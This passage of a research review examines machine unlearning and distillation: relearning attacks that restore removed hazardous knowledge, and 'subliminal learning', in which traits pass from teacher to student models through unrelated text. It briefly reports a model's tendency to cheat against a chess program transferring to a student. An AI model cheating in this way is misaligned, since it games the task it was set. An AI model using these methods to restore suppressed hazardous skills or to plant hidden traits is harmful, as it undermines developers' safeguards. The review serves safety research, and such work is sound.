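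*UNO* (2025) found equally mixed results with image-generating models. After brief retraining on a few forgotten examples, the unlearned models trained on photographs of faces all produced more of the forgotten images than the control did, while those trained on handwritten digits all produced fewer. So slow recovery on one kind of data doesn't show that a method erases knowledge in general.

The models also need to start from similar scores, because a larger rise could otherwise just reflect a lower starting point. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares versions with nearly the same accuracy after unlearning. In that comparison, its method, which targets minor components of a model's internal representations, allowed less recovery than the alternative.

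Das and Roy (2026) also matched starting scores when they tested their unlearning method, LOCUS, in *Where, What, and How to Forget*. LOCUS finds the parts of a model that matter most for answering hazardous questions and changes them in ways meant to spare its other abilities. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered average accuracy across biology, chemistry and computer security from 62.1% to 38.9% while keeping about 96% of general performance. Guessing would give 25%, so the model kept over a third of its advantage over guessing.

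The model treated with LOCUS generally recovered more slowly than models treated with other methods, but Das and Roy describe its recovery as delayed rather than prevented. This supports the claim that LOCUS is more durable than those methods. To find out whether the recovery came from leftover knowledge or new learning, they would need to compare the model with one that had never trained on the hazardous material.

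### What the definition of unlearning leaves open

The position paper by Yoon, Jun and No argues that unlearning means matching a model retrained without the data. By that definition, a test of unlearning needs the retrained model as a control, but many benchmarks don't include one. TOFU compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, though several later studies that used TOFU left out the comparison. MUSE uses a retrained model to test for privacy leaks, but judges memorisation by how closely the outputs resemble the original text. WMDP has no retrained model and only measures whether accuracy on hazardous questions falls.

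Without a comparison to a model retrained without the material to be forgotten, a lower score always looks better. A model that refuses every question can score zero, whereas a retrained model would sometimes guess correctly or be partly right. Yoon, Jun and No also consider a model that has to unlearn mathematical solutions its developers used without permission. It may stop reproducing them but still solve similar problems. By their definition, this is a failure only if a model retrained without the solutions could not solve those problems.

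Their argument clarifies what researchers can claim, but meeting the definition would not make a model safe. Developers often can't list every document that contributed to a hazardous skill. Even if they could, a model retrained without those documents might still have part of the skill, as the chess models trained without any checks did. An unlearned model that exactly matched such a retrained model would meet the definition and still produce plenty of correct outputs for a selector to pick as training data.

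## Distillation: what a model's outputs pass on

The generate-select-retrain loop is a form of distillation in which the teacher and the student start as the same model. Ordinary distillation uses two models, so researchers can vary either one and see what the student learns. This helps them distinguish what a model's outputs pass on from what its weights already encode.

### A new model trained on a suppressed model's outputs

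Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a hidden skill survives when a new model learns only from a suppressed model's outputs. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, then tried to remove its knowledge of Korean. They also taught a 300-million-parameter model arithmetic, then tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

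Researchers suppressed the unwanted skill with one of three unlearning methods. The suppressed model then became the teacher of a student with the same design but random initial weights. The student learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. The researchers then retrained the models on the removed material for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and recording the best score reached with any of them. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers. In some cases they were about as slow as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data.

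MaxEnt, one of the unlearning methods, trains the teacher to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on unwanted material. On Korean text, this raised the average prediction error from 3.47 to 12.38 nats, close to the roughly 12.45 that blind guessing among the vocabulary's roughly 256,000 tokens would give. The teacher's weights might still hold a good deal of Korean, but its predictions are so close to uniform that a student can learn almost nothing about Korean by copying them.

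A teacher that retains more of an unlearned capability passes more of it on to its student. After unlearning with RMU, the arithmetic teacher still had 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% after MaxEnt, and the RMU teacher's student was less resistant to relearning than the MaxEnt teacher's student.

Training a whole new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights instead of discarding them. Their method, UNDO, computes

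θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N,

where N is random noise, β is its scale, and α sets how much of the old weights to give up. The damaged model then learns from the outputs of the undamaged one until it works again. A larger α made the removed skill harder to relearn, but also made the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of retraining on filtered data for 60–80% of the computation, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

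The results were less clear on Gemma-2-2B, a released model with about two billion parameters. UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge in biology and computer security, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test. Some other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they trained the model too little, because the distillation used only 0.015% as much text as pretraining.

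### The same outputs from different weights

Another experiment in the paper matters more for the loop. Lee and colleagues trained a filtered model without any Korean text, the material they wanted to exclude, then taught two students to match its outputs. One student started from random weights and the other from the full model, which had already learned Korean. Both learned to imitate the filtered model almost perfectly, in Korean as well as English. When the researchers then trained both students on Korean, the one that started from the full model relearned it quickly, while the other was about as slow as the filtered model.

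The difference was in the weights and not in the outputs, which is evidence against restoring a suppressed skill by training a new model on everything the suppressed model writes. Most of the skill will not transfer unless a selector finds and keeps the rare outputs that show it.

The finding is much weaker evidence about a loop that retrains the model that wrote the outputs. That model keeps whatever the suppression left in its weights, and training can bring it out even if the text contributes little, as harmless retraining did for many unlearned models. STaR keeps this advantage too, because it starts each round from the original model's weights, not random ones. A model trained on filtered data has less to gain from keeping its weights, which hold only related knowledge and whatever the filter missed.

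### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up traits from its teacher that its training text doesn't show, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls, had it continue lists of random-looking numbers, and filtered out any reply that contained anything else. They then trained a second copy of the same base model on the lists, without the instruction, and it often named the owl as its favourite animal. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models and less consistent in Qwen2.5-7B. It failed when the teacher and student came from different base models.

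Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the explanation that Cloud and colleagues proposed, which relies on a shared starting point. A simplified calculation gives the idea. Suppose the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + δ, where δ is small. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J is a matrix describing how the outputs respond to the weights. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

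δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore moves the student partly towards the teacher's weights, and its answers about animals may change as a result. The argument fails if the two models started from unrelated weights, because a small δ then no longer separates them.

If a model trains on its own unselected outputs, δ is zero and there is no hidden trait to move towards. By this argument, the push has to come from the selector. (The gains that Alemohammad and colleagues found without a selector would need another explanation.)

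Selecting training data can pass on a trait even if no model with that trait wrote the data. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) experimented with logit-linear selection in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The method starts from existing pairs of responses, one marked as better, and scores each pair by how much the instruction "You really love owls" shifts a model towards the better response. Students trained on the highest-scoring pairs can pick up a preference for owls. A model that selects the training data in a loop might similarly pass on its own leanings along with the qualities it was meant to select for.

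*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific mechanism. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. The instruction to love an animal acts much like such a vector, and training on the number lists gives the student a similar one. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, the vector did not change the model's stated preference, and the student did not acquire the preference.

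Part of a vector's effect is specific to one model, which would explain why transfer between models is weak. Tang and colleagues measured this transfer in small Pythia models. Among students that named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control did, the median gain was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model. It was 6 points when the two had the same initial weights but were trained on the data in a different order, and 0.8 points when both the initial weights and the order differed.

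### The dispute over low-rank training

Most of these experiments trained the student with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. To save computing resources, LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The rank of the addition is the number of independent directions in which it can change the matrix. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA. With 10,000 examples, the effect was strongest at an intermediate rank (8 for cats and 64 for eagles), and it vanished when they trained all the weights.

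The effect also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained one student with Qwen's standard system prompt, a short introduction that names the model and its maker. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about animals when tested with the same prompt, but in 13% when the prompt was empty, not far above the 9% it started from.

In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) biased the teacher with a trained steering vector, which worked better than an instruction. The students picked up the bias even when they were trained without LoRA and all their weights changed.

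Feng and colleagues answered the LoRA argument by pointing out that Nief's team had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need larger ones. When Feng's team tuned the rate for each rank, the peak in the middle disappeared and transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 number lists, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also produced a strong preference. More passes over the same data did not have this effect. At high ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 lists produced less transfer than two passes over 25,800.

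LoRA is therefore not necessary for subliminal learning, though Nief's team was right that training all the weights on a small dataset passes on very little. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting the student favours simple changes, such as a fondness for cats. Penalising large changes to the weights also strengthened the effect. Their reply does not address the finding about system prompts, because they tested their students with the same prompt they had used in training.

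Anyone retraining a large model on a small budget would probably use LoRA, so the conditions that favour subliminal learning are common. But in these experiments, the models passed on a liking for an animal, which is very different from a missing skill.

### Passing on a preference and passing on a skill

A model that comes to prefer owls already knew what an owl was. The number lists only had to shift its preference among familiar animals, which takes very little information. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the lists with random ones that matched only how often each number had come first in the teacher's lists. The random lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. A set of frequencies can apparently shift a preference, but it is hard to see how it could teach a model chemistry. *Subliminal learning* may be too strong a name for some of these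 results. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual tests cannot distinguish a student that has taken on the teacher's liking for owls from one that has taken on only the concept of an owl.

Skills are a harder test. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) invented a skill that no model could have learned in pretraining. They created a small neural network with 420 random parameters and trained a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 50,000 examples to predict its outputs. They then had this teacher continue lists of words and answer ordinary questions, filtered out digits and anything related to the task from its responses, and trained a student from the same base model on the rest.

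They scored predictions by the share of the variation in the network's outputs that they explained. Always giving the average output scores zero, and fitting a straight line to each output scores 0.27. The table includes this task, a skill the model already had in a weak form, and a tendency to cheat against a chess program:

| What the teacher had | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Student learned from |
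|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the random network | Almost no valid answers | 0.00 | 0.92 | Sampled text |
| Predictions of the random network | Almost no valid answers | 0.38 | 0.92 | Token probabilities |
| Counting letters | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% | Sampled text |
| Cheating at chess | 10.9% | 58.3% | Nearly 100% | Token probabilities |

The student learned only part of the new skill, and only when it was trained on the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely tokens at each position. When trained on the text alone, it learned to answer in the right format, with four whole numbers, but its predictions were no better than the average. The effect was also weaker for two other random networks. Still, the student learned more than a preference. A steering vector trained directly on the task did as well as the student on ordinary inputs, but much worse on inputs halfway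 between the whole numbers used in training.

The letter-counting result is more relevant to a partly learned or suppressed skill. Training on ordinary text was enough to more than double the student's accuracy, although the text contained nothing about counting or spelling. A control student was trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts, which amounts to one round of self-training without a selector, and its accuracy stayed at 26.6%. The improvement came from the teacher's extra training on 39,600 labelled counting problems and reached the student through unrelated text.

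The letter-counting ability did not transfer to a different model. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B scored 9.8% before training on the teacher's answers and 9.5% afterwards, though it reached 80.9% when trained on direct examples of the task.

Exact passages seem to pass on even less readily than skills. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a student memorised 706 of the examples used for distillation. When the researchers removed those examples and trained a new student, it memorised only four others. The teacher had trained on the full set both times, but the new student did not memorise any of the removed examples from it.

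### Where the data stops being self-generated

In the letter-counting experiment, a model from the same base wrote all the training text, yet the student still gained something from outside. The origin of the information that changes the model is therefore a better test of whether data are self-generated than who wrote the text.

In an experiment by Tang and colleagues, a student model trained on text it wrote itself, but a biased teacher determined what it learned. The student wrote continuations of ordinary documents, and the teacher supplied a probability for every possible next token at each position. Training moved the student towards those probabilities. A few hundred samples, reused many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. A selector that checks each step of an answer shapes what a model learns in a similar way.

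When an unfiltered teacher writes about the excluded subject, its outputs state the missing knowledge explicitly. Experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and with Cai and colleagues' worked solutions showed that this works well for harmless subjects such as maths. However, the student usually acquires only some of the teacher's abilities. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026), a position paper, warns that a student can match its teacher on the main test and still lack other abilities. In *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026), students picked up some of a teacher's knowledge about domains missing from their own training data, but this knowledge was easily lost when they later learned from other teachers.

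If a developer trained filtered and unfiltered versions of a model from the same initial weights, harmless text from the unfiltered version could in principle pass some of the excluded skill to the filtered one. The closest evidence comes from OLMo models that shared initial weights but were trained on different text. There, 37% of Tang's students beat every control, with a median gain of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 9.6 points when teacher and student were the same model. Transfer might be stronger between two versions that differed only by a filter, because they would share much more of their training text. But the transferred traits were again preferences, and a new skill barely passed through sampled text even between copies of one model.

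In another borderline case, someone puts material in a model's prompt, records how the model responds, and trains a copy to respond the same way without the prompt. Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) did this in *DUET* with an instruction to behave as if the model had never known the Harry Potter books. Their forget set was just 100 questions about the books. In an example they give, the model's most likely first words were names from the books before training and words such as "Unfortunately" afterwards.

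That prompt changed a tendency and contained no new facts. If the prompt had been a document, any new facts would have come from the document. The model would have needed only to be able to read it, an ability that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models kept. The loop would then be a roundabout way of training on the missing text.

Prompts also convey some skills poorly. When Dubiński and colleagues tried to explain their random network to the untrained model in a prompt, its predictions were worse than always answering with the average, even with 128 worked examples. For letter counting, the best instruction raised accuracy only from 27.3% to 29.8%. If a prompt has so little effect while it is present, a copy trained to imitate the prompted model's responses should not learn much more.

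In the last case, a model expands a short seed text into many different training documents. Tang and colleagues used this method to create some of their biased teachers. Qwen3-32B, which is about 200 times the size of the models they were training, wrote documents that presented a particular animal as the one people love most. Training on about 500 of these documents was enough for the small models to acquire the preference and be able to pass it on to students.

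As the researchers deleted the statements of preference from more of the documents, less of the preference reached the students. The transfer was negligible once the statements were gone from every document, so nearly all of it had come from the statements rather than the prose around them. First-person statements gave the teacher a stronger preference than third-person statements did, but less of it reached the students.

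In that experiment, both the claim and the writing came from outside the model that learned from them. If a filtered model expanded a seed text itself, only the seed would come from outside. The model could rephrase the seed's facts and connect them with what it had learned from permitted text, which might help it use those facts. It could not supply excluded facts that the seed neither stated nor implied. It would probably invent something where it knew too little, as Rathi and Radford's filtered models did with medicine. Comparing each new document with the seed would catch contradictions but not false additions.
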